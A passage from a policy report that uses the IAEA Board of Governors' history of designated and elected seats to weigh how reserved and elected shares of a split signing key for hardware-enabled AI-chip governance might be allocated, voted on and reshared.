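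South Africa gave up its weapons and joined the NPT in 1991. Nelson Mandela became president in May 1994, but the list the Board sent out the following month, in the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1994), still named Egypt. South Africa regained the seat sometime after that term. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a page by the South African foreign ministry (DIRCO) last updated in March 2006, says the country holds Africa's only designated seat because of its "advanced nuclear infrastructure". When South Africa took the Board's chair in 2016, SAnews' *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* called the country "one of the permanent members".

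South Africa therefore went without the seat for at least eighteen years. In 1977 the Board set no conditions for its return, and could hardly have done so, since officially the country had lost the seat only because another state ranked above it. South Africa did not regain the seat immediately after giving up its weapons, accepting full inspections and holding a democratic election. A state that loses a key share would have a stronger reason to change its behaviour if it knew in advance how to regain the share.

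### Russia keeps its seat

In June 2026 the European Union objected to the conduct of Russia, a designated member of the Board, without trying to remove it. The EEAS statement acknowledges that the Board's decision "is based on Article VI.A.1", the paragraph on technical advancement, but calls it "unacceptable" that Russia continues to violate the territory of another member. The EU argued that membership brings obligations as well as privileges, and that designated members above all must respect the principles of the UN Charter. Eleven states, including Ukraine and Britain, joined the statement.

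Nigeria had argued much the same in 1976, with Soviet support, when Britain, France and West Germany wanted to look only at the paperwork. Russia now relies on the strict reading of Article VI that South Africa had defended, so governments' views on whether conduct matters seem to depend a good deal on which state is being judged.

Refusing Russia would also require a claim further from the truth than the one used to refuse South Africa. If the Board ruled that Russia was no longer among the ten most advanced states in the world, none of the ten would be in Eastern Europe. Article VI would then require the Board to designate the most advanced state in that area, which is Russia. To keep Russia out, the Board would also have to claim that a state such as the Czech Republic or Ukraine had overtaken it.

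The Board might have had the votes to exclude Russia. In March 2022, 26 of its 35 members supported a resolution deploring Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites, and only Russia and China opposed it. But members risk less by condemning a state than by excluding it. Russia builds reactors and enriches uranium for many of them, and the Agency has needed Russian consent to work at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russian troops seized that month. Egypt could replace South Africa with little disruption to the Agency's work, but no other Eastern European state could replace Russia in the same way.

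### Four ways to choose the holders of chip shares

A chip arrangement could copy the Board and let the current holders of reserved shares, or all current holders, name the next ones. They would know the system and would have to work with whomever they chose. They could also settle a close case quietly, as the Board seems to do for Argentina and Brazil. But they might protect each other's places. Because chip production changes faster than nuclear technology, this would soon be visible. The list would stay the same while production figures moved, or newcomers would only come in through extra places. The elected holders would be the main safeguard, but only if they outnumbered the reserved holders, as they do on the Board.

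Election by all member states would give the buyers of chips a say in who can switch them off. It would also let voters refuse a state for its conduct without having to claim that its factories had fallen behind. But a majority can shut out a minority, even one it has promised to help. The General Conference of 1961 approved extra seats for Africa and the Middle East by acclamation, but elected no African state to the Board in the same session. India's governor found this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly", according to Mayhew. Britain then proposed that two African states take part without a vote. Some members called this "second-class membership", but Ghana and Tunisia eventually accepted. In a chip arrangement, Taiwan would be most at risk of exclusion, since many governments would vote against it to please Beijing. If a state with a large share of production kept losing to states with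 none, the reserved shares would in effect be ordinary elected ones.

The Board's history offers a compromise between these two methods. In 1970 Lebanon and the United Arab Republic proposed replacing the designated seats with ten members elected each year by the outgoing Board, with a fixed number from each area. Mayhew records that no delegation commented when the Board next met. Under the proposal, incumbents would still have chosen the members, but without claiming that those chosen were the most advanced. The Board could then have turned South Africa down without saying anything about Egypt's reactors. But the seats would no longer have been reserved for technical leaders, and a chip producer would be asking for that kind of reservation.

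A technical panel could weigh evidence that diplomats cannot, such as how many working chips a factory gets from each wafer. It could also recognise that two states are too close to rank. Finding neutral members would be hard, because most people who understand leading-edge production work or have worked for TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASML or one of the big chip designers. The panel would also have to decide how much each kind of evidence counts, and whoever appointed the members could influence that decision. Drafters could test for this by giving the same evidence to two separately chosen panels and checking whether they list the same states.

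A published formula leaves the least room for favouritism, because any state could work out its own rank and dispute the figures. It would also stop governments from disguising a complaint about conduct as a judgement about technology. But the data are weak. Given the margin of error in Epoch AI's estimates, a state credited with 6% of production could have anywhere from 4% to 9%, and one credited with 5% could have from about 3.3% to 7.5%, so the ranking would be close to guesswork. Firms would also have to disclose their production records, and governments could subsidise whatever the formula counted. It would be a clear sign of trouble if a place changed hands only because a statistician had revised an old estimate.

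The best arrangement is probably a mixture. A formula could settle the clear cases, which on present figures means the leaders at each stage, and a panel could decide the close ones and publish its reasons. The member states as a whole could then reject a designated state, but only by a large majority and on stated grounds. Another decision like the one in 1977 would still be possible, but the states making it would have to do so openly.

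### Losing a share for misconduct

If a state can lose its share for misconduct, the treaty has to define misconduct narrowly. In Rio, a complaint about apartheid grew to include Chile and South Korea before the committee's meeting ended. A chip arrangement could limit the offences to breaches of the arrangement itself, such as loading a false public key at the factory, secretly extending old rules for a state's own data centres, or making AI chips without the guarantee processor. Inspectors could look for evidence of each offence, and an accused government could respond to the charge.

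War is harder to leave out of the grounds for refusing a state, because a holder that had invaded a neighbour could use its share to help block the neighbour's operating licences. The treaty could bar states at war from decisions about each other's chips. The other holders then wouldn't have to agree on who was to blame.

Removing a state can also hurt the organisation more than the offender. In 1982 the General Conference narrowly rejected Israel's credentials, a year after Israeli aircraft bombed an Iraqi reactor. The United States walked out and suspended its participation for several months. A major chip producer that lost its share could do more damage than that by going back to making unrestricted chips. Suspending it for a fixed time, with continued inspections and clear terms for return, would give it less reason to leave than removal would. No penalty is likely to work against the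 United States, because there would be few chips left to govern if it withdrew.

Barring an accused state from voting makes its removal harder to block only if the number of signatures required also falls. Suppose ten states hold one share each, and any seven can issue new shares that leave the accused out. The accused needs three allies to block this, because only six states would then be left to sign. If it has to abstain, three allies are still enough, because seven of the other nine must sign. Abstentions do not reduce the number of signatures a split key requires, whereas they can reduce the number of votes needed on the IAEA Board. If the requirement fell to six of the other nine, the accused would need four allies.

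Barring an accused state from voting on its own case does not help much if two accused states can protect each other. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights for serious breaches of its values, but only after all the other members agree that the breach exists. When Poland faced this procedure from 2017, Hungary promised to block it. Hungary soon faced the same procedure, so each could veto action against the other. The vetoes in Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement would protect approvers even more, since presumably none could be removed against its will.

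The Board had an easier task in 1977 because designations last only one year. It gave the next term to another state and did not have to expel South Africa. Reserved shares could work the same way, each lapsing after a year unless seven of the ten holders agreed to renew it. A state accused of misconduct would then need six allies to keep its share, instead of the three it needed under the expulsion rule. But any four holders could also remove a state that had done nothing wrong, and could threaten to do so every year.

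## Deciding how many places to reserve

Elected members outnumber designated ones on today's Board, so the designated states cannot renew their own places by their votes alone, although they could until 1973. Designated members held 13 of the 23 seats on the first Board, in 1957. States that expected to receive nuclear help had tried to prevent this majority while the Statute was being drafted.

### From sixteen seats to twenty-three

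American officials first considered giving contributors extra votes as well as seats. Bechhoefer and Stein, who both advised the American negotiators, describe these early ideas in *Atoms for Peace* (1957). An American outline allowed the main contributors to have special voting rights on matters such as allocating nuclear fuel. The negotiators also considered weighting votes by contribution, but could not work out how to compare contributions of different materials. They rejected permanent seats because nobody could write lasting criteria for them. That left equal votes and a yearly designation, under which a leading state keeps its seat as long as it leads, even if it gives the Agency nothing.

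The eight governments behind the August 1955 draft all had uranium or advanced nuclear programmes, and they reserved ten of the Board's sixteen seats. Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union then joined the talks. According to Mayhew, the twelve governments considered Boards of up to 24 members and settled on 23. Reserved seats rose from ten to thirteen and elected seats from six to ten, so the reserved share fell from 63% to 57%.

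India gave its warning of a "colonial situation" during these talks, in March 1956. It was also the first to suggest dividing the world into eight areas, and the rule based on those areas gave it a reserved seat on the first Board. By October 1956 its representative, Homi Bhabha, was telling other delegations that the formula was a compromise by all sides and that India would support it.

More than eighty states met in New York that autumn to adopt the Statute. Most of them had taken no direct part in the negotiations, and some tried to change the balance of the Board. A Philippine motion would have let the General Conference fill the three places for other producers and a supplier. The motion never came to a vote, but it would have left ten reserved seats and thirteen elected ones, so the designated members would have lost their majority.

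Liberia proposed splitting Africa and the Middle East into two areas, each with a guaranteed elected seat. The proposal lost by 31 votes to 15, with 20 abstentions. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked only for "the understanding" that the combined area would have two elected seats. Mexico announced that Latin America would then demand the same. The vote on their amendment was tied, 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions, so it failed.

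A simple majority would not have carried the Egyptian proposal, because changing the draft took two-thirds of the votes, or 35 of the 52 cast. Smith (1956), in *Observations on the IAEA Conference*, a confidential American memorandum written a week after the conference closed, remarks that this procedure "paid off excellently". About half of some sixty amendments passed, but none that the United States opposed. The United States and the Soviet Union both refused to change the composition of the Board. The United States feared delay, and the Soviet Union wanted to protect the special places for Poland and Czechoslovakia.

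The conference then approved Article VI by 71 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Most of the critics voted for it despite having failed to change it, and they won concessions in return. Bechhoefer and Stein list two on the Board itself. The conference put a general review of the Statute on the agenda of the fifth General Conference, due in 1961, and delegates made clear that the review would cover the Board's composition. The conference also gave African, Asian and Latin American states all six elected places on the Preparatory Commission, which named the first designated members. Indonesia and Pakistan won more powers for the General Conference, where every state has a vote. It could now discuss anything within the scope of the Statute, make recommendations to the Board and to members, and decide questions that the Board referred to it.

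Smith suspected another reason for the goodwill. He thought many countries did not expect to depend on the Agency, because they could get reactors and fuel faster through a direct agreement with the United States or Britain than from an organisation run by 23 governments. The general acceptance of the Statute and its controls might therefore prove "somewhat illusory". If he was right, these countries may also have had less reason to fight over seats on the Board.

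### An unwritten promise and two more seats

African and Middle Eastern states still expected a second elected seat because of an unwritten understanding that South Africa later described to the Board. When Egypt won a seat in October 1957 but Morocco did not, these states had no rule to appeal to, because the only text that would have promised two seats was an amendment that had failed on a tied vote a year earlier.

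In 1960 the General Conference recommended that the Board draft an amendment to give Africa and the Middle East better representation. Mayhew describes the proposals that followed. South Africa wanted two more elected seats, one guaranteed to the area and the other expected to go there. Argentina feared that Latin America would lose floating seats under this plan and proposed two more designated seats instead, one for each area. The Soviet Union complained of the West's "automatic voting majority" and wanted to divide the whole Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral states.

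Iraq and Mexico proposed the version that passed, which added two elected seats and wrote the number for each area into the Statute, with three for Latin America and three for Africa and the Middle East. In 1956 Mexico had treated a gain for Africa and the Middle East as a reason for Latin America to claim one too, but this time the two areas made their claims together. Canada said that it would vote in favour "without enthusiasm", and only Argentina opposed the amendment on the Board. It took effect in February 1963. By that autumn Morocco was on the Board, six years after losing the election that started the dispute.

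### The ratio since 1957

The table compares the number of designated seats with the size of the whole Board each time the formula changed. It also includes the 1999 amendment, which is not in force because too few IAEA members have accepted it. The voting columns assume that every Board member votes. A majority is then half the seats, rounded down, plus one, and the smallest group that can block a two-thirds vote is a third of the seats, rounded down, plus one.

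| Formula | Designated seats | Share | Votes for a majority | Do the designated members have one? | Votes to block two-thirds | Can the designated members block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 of 23 | 57% | 12 | yes, with 1 to spare | 8 | yes, with 5 to spare |
| 1963 | 13 of 25 | 52% | 13 | yes, exactly | 9 | yes, with 4 to spare |
| 1973 | 12 of 34 | 35% | 18 | no, 6 short | 12 | yes, exactly |
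| Since 1984 | 13 of 35 | 37% | 18 | no, 5 short | 12 | yes, with 1 to spare |
| 1999 text | 18 of 43 | 42% | 22 | no, 4 short | 15 | yes, with 3 to spare |

The Board's composition changed greatly in 1973, under a formula the General Conference had approved in 1970 by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. The formula abolished the three reserved seats for other producers and a supplier, raised the number of world leaders from five to nine and increased the elected seats from 12 to 22. The designated members lost their majority but kept exactly the twelve votes needed to block a budget.

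In 1985 Belgium's governor called Spain's proposal for a Board of 44 perhaps "the only way out" because it preserved the "blocking third". He said that this might seem regrettable, but that no revision without a blocking third had any chance of success.

In the passage Mayhew quotes, Belgium does not name the states that were to hold this third. The Western states are a better guess than the designated members, who included the Soviet Union and India and seldom had a common interest. On the 35-member Board, the United States and Canada had two seats and Western Europe had eight, four designated and four elected. With Japan and Australia, that makes twelve, exactly the number needed to block. Spain's plan gave North America two seats and Western Europe eleven, which with Japan and Australia makes fifteen, again exactly the number needed on a Board of 44. The match could be a coincidence, but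 it would explain why Belgium thought Western governments could accept nine more seats.

The number of reserved places matters less than how many are held by states that vote together. The nuclear list always included states from both sides of the Cold War. The five-member list for the whole chip supply chain consists of the United States and four states that rely on it for part of their security. Five shares held by these states would give more control than five divided between rivals.

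### Fair shares or a workable size

The 1973 formula satisfied African and Asian states for only four years. In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia, which would have enlarged the Board to 39. Africa had 25 of the Agency's 109 members, or 23%, but 15% of the seats. The Middle East and South Asia had 16 members, or 15%, but 10% of the seats.

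Britain doubted that a larger Board would stay efficient, or that many states wanted the extra work, and the United States wanted technology and money to count as well as geography. Canada said in 1978 that nobody had made the case for more representation. The sponsors cut their request to one seat for each of the two areas, but could not get agreement even on that. By 1981 the United States was saying openly that the Board did not need to grow because it was already among the largest bodies of its kind in the UN system.

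One obstacle was the members' growing habit of waiting for consensus. Senegal pointed out in 1978 that the previous enlargement had passed by a vote, against opposition. After that the members kept consulting and postponing, which in effect let the states that were content with the Board veto any change. Pakistan warned that refusing a small increase would lead to a demand for a much larger one, and that the Board could end up with more than forty seats. The main proposals of 1985 and 1986 were both for 44 seats.

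Egypt argued in 1983 that the Board was becoming less representative as the Agency grew. The Board had seated 23 of 60 members (38%) in 1957, 25 of 75 (33%) in 1963 and 34 of 103 (33%) in 1973. Nearly all of that decline had happened by 1963, and the second enlargement kept pace with membership. Egypt's complaint fits the years since then much better, as the Board now seats 35 of 182 members (19%).

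According to a 1995 IAEA report, the African Group later asked for the Board to be fixed at one third of the membership, which today would mean about 61 seats. The report also gives arguments for keeping the Board's current size: some UN bodies seat an even smaller share of their members, and the Board's rules let other states take part in its meetings without a vote. Sixteen delegations opposed any change in size, and another sixteen expressed no view. According to the IAEA's 1994 report, the states consulted that year had generally found the arrangement for states not on the Board satisfactory. Argentina, which is seldom off the Board for long, wrote then that the Board's size was practically the maximum for efficient work.

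The United States had made the efficiency argument most fully in 1987, in a paper that Mayhew summarises. It said that a Board of 44 would find it harder to agree, put more pressure on its chair, rely more on bargaining between blocs and cost more. Such a Board might also start to act like a legislature, reducing the General Conference's role. Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied that more seats would satisfy Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, give medium-sized countries without nuclear weapons a larger role and ease the pressure on the chair.

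The American paper probably exaggerated the danger of enlarging the Board. The Executive Council of the Chemical Weapons Convention has functioned with 41 members since 1997. But the supporters of enlargement had their own interests. Excluding floating seats, Spain's plan would have raised Africa's share of the Board from 14% to 18% and Western Europe's from 23% to 25%, largely through three new designated seats for countries such as Spain. Latin America would have gained a seat, but its share would have fallen from 17% to 16%, and Chile objected for that reason. In 1988, after eleven years of debate, the Board still had 35 seats.

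### States that belong to no area

An extra seat would not have helped members that belonged to none of the eight areas. A state can stand for election only as part of an area, and the governments already in that area decide whom to admit. They need not answer an application, and the Agency's staff cannot place a state in an area. A state outside every area could reach the Board only as one of the ten most advanced in the world in atomic energy technology.

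Kazakhstan complained in 2021 that it had been trying to join an area for thirty years. In 2023 it circulated a list of 17 members in the same position. Most were small or little involved in the Agency's work, such as Palau and Tonga, but the list also included Israel, Uzbekistan and Cambodia. The General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the areas to be flexible.

Disagreement over Israel makes the problem hard to solve for everyone. In 1996 the President of the General Conference read out a statement that sovereign equality requires every member to belong to an area. Iran and Pakistan objected that this was in effect an Israeli proposal from the year before. Morocco defended the statement and advised Israel to follow the example of South Africa, which the African group had welcomed back after apartheid.

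In November 2024, a group of sympathetic states proposed penalizing any area that left an application unanswered. The area would lose, one time only, the right to nominate a candidate for one of its seats, so that an excluded state could have the seat. The group also proposed an area for each of the 17 excluded states to join. Neither proposal made much progress.

Kazakhstan did better by threatening to contest an election. Shortly before the General Conference of September 2025, it announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East's elected seat, although it was the Philippines' turn. Delegates negotiated on the conference floor and agreed that the Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless someone objected before the Board met in November. The Philippines got its seat, and Kazakhstan joined the group. Its entry depended more on negotiation than on geography,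 since the sympathisers had wanted to place it in Eastern Europe.

A chip arrangement that elected some of its key holders by area would probably exclude the same states, and Taiwan as well. A drafter could avoid this by listing every party's area in an annex to the treaty, so that a state joins an area when it joins the arrangement. This would be much easier at the start than later, when each area's existing members would have seats to protect. The drafter could also reserve one elected share for states that no area accepts.

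### Buyers, hosts and bystanders

Most states make no AI chips, and their relation to the states that do resembles one that Bechhoefer and Stein saw in the Agency. They expected that suppliers of nuclear material would probably never ask the Agency for help, that states with some uranium or skill would both give and receive, and that the remaining states, a majority of the members, would mostly receive. States without chip production differ more among themselves than the Agency's recipients did, because some buy many chips, some provide the land and power for other countries' data centres, and some have hardly any chips.

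Buyers have the strongest claim to a share. Under the flexHEG design, a government or company could lose the use of chips it has paid for if the signers stopped issuing new files. A country that received a reactor in 1960 could lose its vote at the Agency, or the goodwill of the Agency's inspectors, and still have a working reactor. Buyers could reasonably ask for votes on any rule that affects chips already sold, long notice of changes, and a refund if the signers disable a chip without finding a violation.

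Countries that host data centres can bargain with access to them. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres that will run on American chips, and inspectors can check such sites only if the government lets them in. A host might therefore ask for a say in how inspections work, rather than a vote on everything. It could also ask for notice before a data centre that local hospitals or banks depend on is disabled.

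States with few chips have little to bargain with, but their claim is closest to India's in 1956. They would live with the effects of AI systems, such as cyberattacks or lost export work, under rules made by the countries that profit from those systems. Their interests can conflict with those of buyers, who want their chips to keep running. If buyers won all the elected shares, the states that might prefer stricter rules would have none. The African and Asian sponsors of 1977 could campaign together because they all wanted more seats. States with many chips and states with few may not share a goal, so a drafter of chip rules might set a separate quota for each group.

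All of these states would look first at the ratio of elected to reserved places. If each holder has one vote, the reserved holders cannot pass anything alone when there are at least as many elected holders, and cannot block a two-thirds decision alone when there are at least twice as many. With five reserved places, it would take five elected places to stop the reserved holders from passing decisions alone and ten to stop them from blocking. The IAEA formula, applied to chip design and fabrication, produces eleven reserved places, three of them for areas that make no AI chips. Stopping those eleven from blocking would take 22 elected places, for a body of 33. Without those three places, it would take 16, for a body of 24. Reserving places for areas without producers therefore makes it harder to give outsiders a fair ratio in a body of workable size, even though it looks generous to them.

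Producers would presumably insist on a blocking third, as Western governments did on the Board. Five reserved places out of ten to fourteen would give them one without a majority, which is what the designated members have had since 1973. Buyers could accept this for new rules, because blocking a new rule leaves the old one in place. They could hardly accept it for licence renewals, because a chip stops working if its licence expires without being renewed.

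Concessions outside the voting body would also help, as they did in 1956. All parties could have the right to debate any decision, see the evidence behind it and approve the budget. Promises about elected shares should be written into the treaty, since Africa and the Middle East waited six years for seats they thought they had been promised. A review clause would also reassure critics, as it did in New York.

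If producers impose a harsh ratio now, they could lose their customers once Chinese firms have enough unrestricted chips to export. For now, buyers have almost nowhere else to go. In the 1950s a country that disliked the Agency's terms could turn to the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. Today the only likely source of advanced AI chips outside a producers' agreement is China. Its firms supply well under a tenth of the world total and cannot meet demand at home, but their output is growing.

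## Turning a Board seat into a key share

A drafter can count reserved and elected places in the same way for a key as for a board. If all fifteen governors vote, a two-thirds majority needs ten votes, and a key can likewise be split into fifteen shares so that signing needs ten. In both cases, each member counts once and six refusals block a decision. The comparison is weaker after the count, because other people have to carry out a board's decision, whereas chips accept a signature made with ten shares without anyone else's approval.

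### Votes that other people carry out

Under Rule 8 of the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the Director General works under the Board's authority and control. The Board makes decisions, and the staff or member governments carry them out. If a state breaks its safeguards obligations and does not correct the breach, Article XII of the IAEA Statute lets the Board cut off assistance and call for the return of nuclear material, but others must stop the shipments and send the material back. In June 2026, 21 governors voted to order Iran to declare its enriched uranium, but their vote could not by itself open the storerooms.

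This gap makes the Agency slow, but it also protects the members. Staff can object that a meeting lacked a quorum, and a government that thinks the Board has misread the Statute can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice under Article XVII. A chip checks only whether a signature matches a file. If ten holders met in private, without notice or any ground in the treaty for their decision, the chips would accept their signature just as they would one that followed a year of debate, even if a treaty made it illegal.

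Signers depend on other people for one step, which is installing new firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that operators could ignore an update whose rules they disliked. It proposes a periodic licence that names the oldest firmware version a chip may run, so that a chip eventually stops working if its operator skips the update.

A roll call also shows how each member voted, but a signature from a split key looks the same whichever ten holders made it, so governments would probably want a public log of every signing. Even a complete log could not show that no other signature exists. According to *Technical Options*, anyone can prove that a party signed an update by producing the signature, but proving that it did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key.

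A key share also differs from a Board seat because it does not expire. A designated governor's term ends automatically when the next General Conference closes. Under Article XIX, a member that owes two years' contributions or more loses its vote unless the Conference makes an exception, and the Agency only has to stop counting that vote. A key share is a number, so a debtor's or former member's share still works with any nine others until the holders replace the whole set.

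### How resharing works

Cryptographers developed the method of replacing shares, known as proactive secret sharing, in the 1990s to protect against thieves who steal shares gradually. Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *PIVOT*, describe such a thief as a "mobile adversary", who breaks into one holder's system, copies the share and moves on to the next. If the shares were never replaced, a thief who copied one a month from a ten-of-fifteen key would have the key in ten months, without being inside more than one government's system at a time. Sharma and Srivastava's scheme computes a secret function for clients and does not sign files, but it divides its key as a signing scheme would.

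The simplest case keeps the same holders and gives them new shares. In the five-holder example from the start of the report, where the secret is 7 and any three holders can recover it, the holders choose a second curve that equals zero at x = 0, such as x + x². Each holder then adds the curve's height at its own x to its old share.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |
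| Amount added | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| New share | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |

Adding zero at x = 0 does not change the secret. Holders 2, 3 and 4 multiply their new shares by 6, −8 and 3 as before and get 126 − 272 + 153 = 7. If holder 2 used its old share with the other two new ones, the sum would be −29. In a real system, several holders each choose such a curve and everybody adds all of the curves, so no single holder knows the total change.

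*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies the same refresh to ML-DSA, a standardized signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. This matters for chips because *Technical Options* recommends quantum-resistant signatures.

Changing the holders takes more work. Suppose holders 2, 3 and 4 hand the key to three newcomers, A, B and C, any two of whom should be able to sign. The old holders start from their weighted shares, 126, −272 and 153, which add up to 7. Each old holder picks a new random line whose value at x = 0 is its weighted share, then sends each newcomer a different point on that line.

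| | A (x = 1) | B (x = 2) | C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 2: 126 + 2x | 128 | 130 | 132 |
| From holder 3: −272 + 5x | −267 | −262 | −257 |
| From holder 4: 153 + 3x | 156 | 159 | 162 |
| New share (the sum) | 17 | 27 | 37 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 10x, so A and B can recover the secret as 2 × 17 − 27 = 7. The rule has changed from three-of-five to two-of-three, but nobody has seen the secret, and the public key on the chips is the same.

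Between governments that distrust one another, the exchange would need checks around it. A full handover, put together from several published protocols, would run like this:

1. The old holders agree on the new list and the new threshold. In *Towards Threshold Key Exchange Protocols* (2021), the newcomers then tell the old holders that they are ready to receive.
2. Enough old holders to sign split their weighted shares and send out the pieces.
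3. Each sender publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed copy of its numbers, and proves that the number it split matches its certified old share. A newcomer that receives a bad piece can then show everyone who sent it.
4. The newcomers add up their pieces. In *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021), they also add a random curve of their own, which makes the new shares independent of the old ones.
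5. Everyone agrees on a single record of the new set, which then takes effect, and the old holders erase their old shares and working notes.

The weak point is that old holders have to erase their shares. The ML-DSA paper calls old shares "useless" after a refresh, which is true for combining them with new ones. But old shares can still be combined with each other, and the public key has not changed, so if ten of last year's fifteen holders kept their old shares, those ten could still sign. Sharma and Srivastava therefore list secure erasure among their assumptions. At least six of the fifteen old holders have to erase their shares, leaving at most nine, one short of the threshold.

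### What a yearly change would demand

The computing is easy. In a benchmark from *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023), 67 of 100 holders signed in three seconds. In *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), handover traffic grows with the square of the number of holders, so a committee of fifteen would exchange a few hundred messages or some small multiple of that. Changing holders while keeping the same public key is also an established practice. According to Cloudflare, drand, a network whose members jointly publish random numbers, adds and removes members this way by resharing.

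Getting consent is harder. An outgoing IAEA governor has nothing to hand over, so it cannot block its successor by refusing. Blockchain Commons' *Refreshing FROST Shares*, a guide to a widely used threshold signature scheme, explains that changing the group requires at least a threshold of the current holders and sometimes all of them. With a threshold of ten, six holders who disliked the new list could block the handover and keep their shares. A drafter cannot solve this by setting a lower threshold for handovers, because any group with enough shares to pass on a key has enough to use it.

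Giving each signer a separate key is more flexible here, because under *Technical Options* an update can change the list of signers or the number of signatures needed for each kind of decision. A chip could therefore require fewer signatures to change the signers than to change what the chips may do. But every chip then needs the new list. *Topos* (2022), which describes a system for linking blockchains, rejects short-lived public keys because of the overhead and keeps one key while the holders change.

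A drafter could combine the two methods by resharing every year and replacing the public key every few years. Resharing is quick but relies on holders to erase their old shares. A new public key makes old shares useless on every chip that has installed it, even if no one has erased them.

New key holders would need more time to take over than new Board members get. In 2026 the General Conference closed on a Friday and the new Board was due to meet on the Monday, but key holders would first have to install secure equipment, let others inspect it and rehearse the exchange. If firmware expires every three months, the best time for a handover is just after the holders have signed a new version, because they would then have nearly three months to try again if it failed. Changing holders once a year is also too slow as a defence against theft, so the same holders would want to refresh their shares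 several times between handovers.

### Fifteen shares, six of them reserved

Suppose an arrangement has fifteen shares, six reserved for chip-producing states and nine for elected ones. The drafters are considering thresholds of ten and nine, and a double rule requiring at least four reserved and five elected holders. The last column shows how many of the 32,768 possible combinations of holders could sign.

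| Rule | Can the six reserved holders sign alone? | Can they block? | Can the nine elected holders sign alone? | Can they block? | Combinations that can sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 10 of 15 | no | yes, if all six refuse | no, one short | yes, with six | 4,944 |
| Any 9 of 15 | no | no, one short | yes | yes, with seven | 9,949 |
| 4 of 6 and 5 of 9 | no | yes, with three | no | yes, with five | 5,632 |

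Lowering the threshold from ten to nine removes the reserved holders' joint veto. Even at ten that veto is fragile, since the nine elected holders need to win over only one of the six reserved holders. Under the double rule, any three reserved holders can block a decision. Any five elected holders can too, whereas blocking at a threshold of ten takes six. Yet slightly more combinations of holders can sign under the double rule than at ten. States do not choose sides at random, so this column is only a rough guide to how often a body would reach a decision, but it suggests that giving both groups a veto need not cause more deadlock than a plain two-thirds rule.

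Cryptographers can build the double rule into a split key. They write the key as a sum, say 7 = 3 + 4. They share out the 3 among the reserved holders, any four of whom can use it, and the 4 among the elected holders, any five of whom can use it. Because signing involves only multiplication and addition, the two groups' results combine into one ordinary signature. A drafter might not expect that each group can also reshare its own half without the other, so four reserved holders could pass their half to states that nobody had designated. The elected holders could respond only by refusing to sign with the newcomers. On the IAEA Board, by contrast, elected members vote on every designation.

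Suppose one reserved holder loses its place, and the others skip the resharing and give its successor a new, sixteenth share of the same key. The former holder still has a working share. If the threshold is ten, it and the nine elected holders can sign without any current reserved holder. The six reserved states still have six places, but they have lost their veto, because blocking now takes seven refusals. The damage is smaller under the double rule, because the former holder would still need three current reserved holders and five elected ones to produce a signature.

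Resharing helps only if enough holders then erase their old shares. If the five remaining reserved holders erase theirs, the nine elected holders and the departing state still have exactly ten old shares between them, so one of those ten must also erase its share. Because the reserved group depends on someone outside it, it might reasonably insist that all shares stay in tamper-resistant devices that delete old ones under joint supervision.

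Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for a different problem, that an approver could secretly approve two conflicting updates. They would keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that puts a serial number or time stamp on everything it signs. They leave the details to further research.

Skipping the resharing would do more harm among the elected holders. If they served two-year terms, as at the IAEA, four or five of the nine would leave every year. After three elections, thirteen or fourteen former holders would still have working shares, assuming none had returned, and they could sign without any current member.

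### What producers control already

A seat and a share differ most in the power a state has before it receives either. A firm that designs AI chips decides which checks the chips run. It signs their firmware, decides when to update it and chooses its customers, within the limits its government sets. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes extending these powers for national security, for example by making chips require periodic authorisation from the provider of the computing power. Firms and governments could do much of this without a treaty.

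Nuclear suppliers had prior control too. Under Article IX of the Statute, members decide how much nuclear material to offer the Agency and may store it themselves. A supplier could always refuse to supply, but it had rivals, and it had little control over a reactor it had already delivered. A Board seat gave a nuclear state a vote on inspections in countries it did not supply and on reports to the Security Council, neither of which it could arrange alone.

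A reserved key share gives a producer less that is new than a Board seat does, and it requires the producer to give up sole control over its own chips in exchange for a part in controlling everyone's. Chinese firms design few of the world's AI chips, so China would gain a say over far more chips than it gave up sole control of. American firms design nearly all the rest, so the United States would mostly be sharing control it already has. The United States is the state whose participation matters most, but it therefore has the least to gain from the share itself.

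Producers are powerful enough to do without a reserved share before the first jointly controlled chip leaves the factory, but less so afterwards. Once a joint key controls a chip, its designer can no longer change its rules alone, and refusing new sales does not affect the chips already installed. Aarne and Petrie note that leaving would also be slow enough to give the others a chance to react. A factory that could deliver unrestricted chips next year would do little to help a producer that faced a hostile rule next month.

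The control states already have over chips also varies with the stage of production. South Korea could withhold memory and the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, but neither decides what a finished chip checks, and neither could build an AI chip alone if it left the arrangement. They therefore need a reserved share more than the United States does. The United States would mainly need protection as a user of chips. Aarne and Petrie fear that other states could vote to throttle an AI leader's chips or make it share its technology. A large buyer with no chip industry could have its chips throttled too, so this danger is at least as good a reason to give big users a veto as to reserve a share for producers.

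The opposite conclusion is that producers will not join without a reserved share. Aarne and Petrie's doubt that a major state would accept shared voting without a veto gives it some support. But they also think that a state might accept being outvoted if it were uncertain enough whether it would ever be the target. And there are other ways to protect a state that has no veto:

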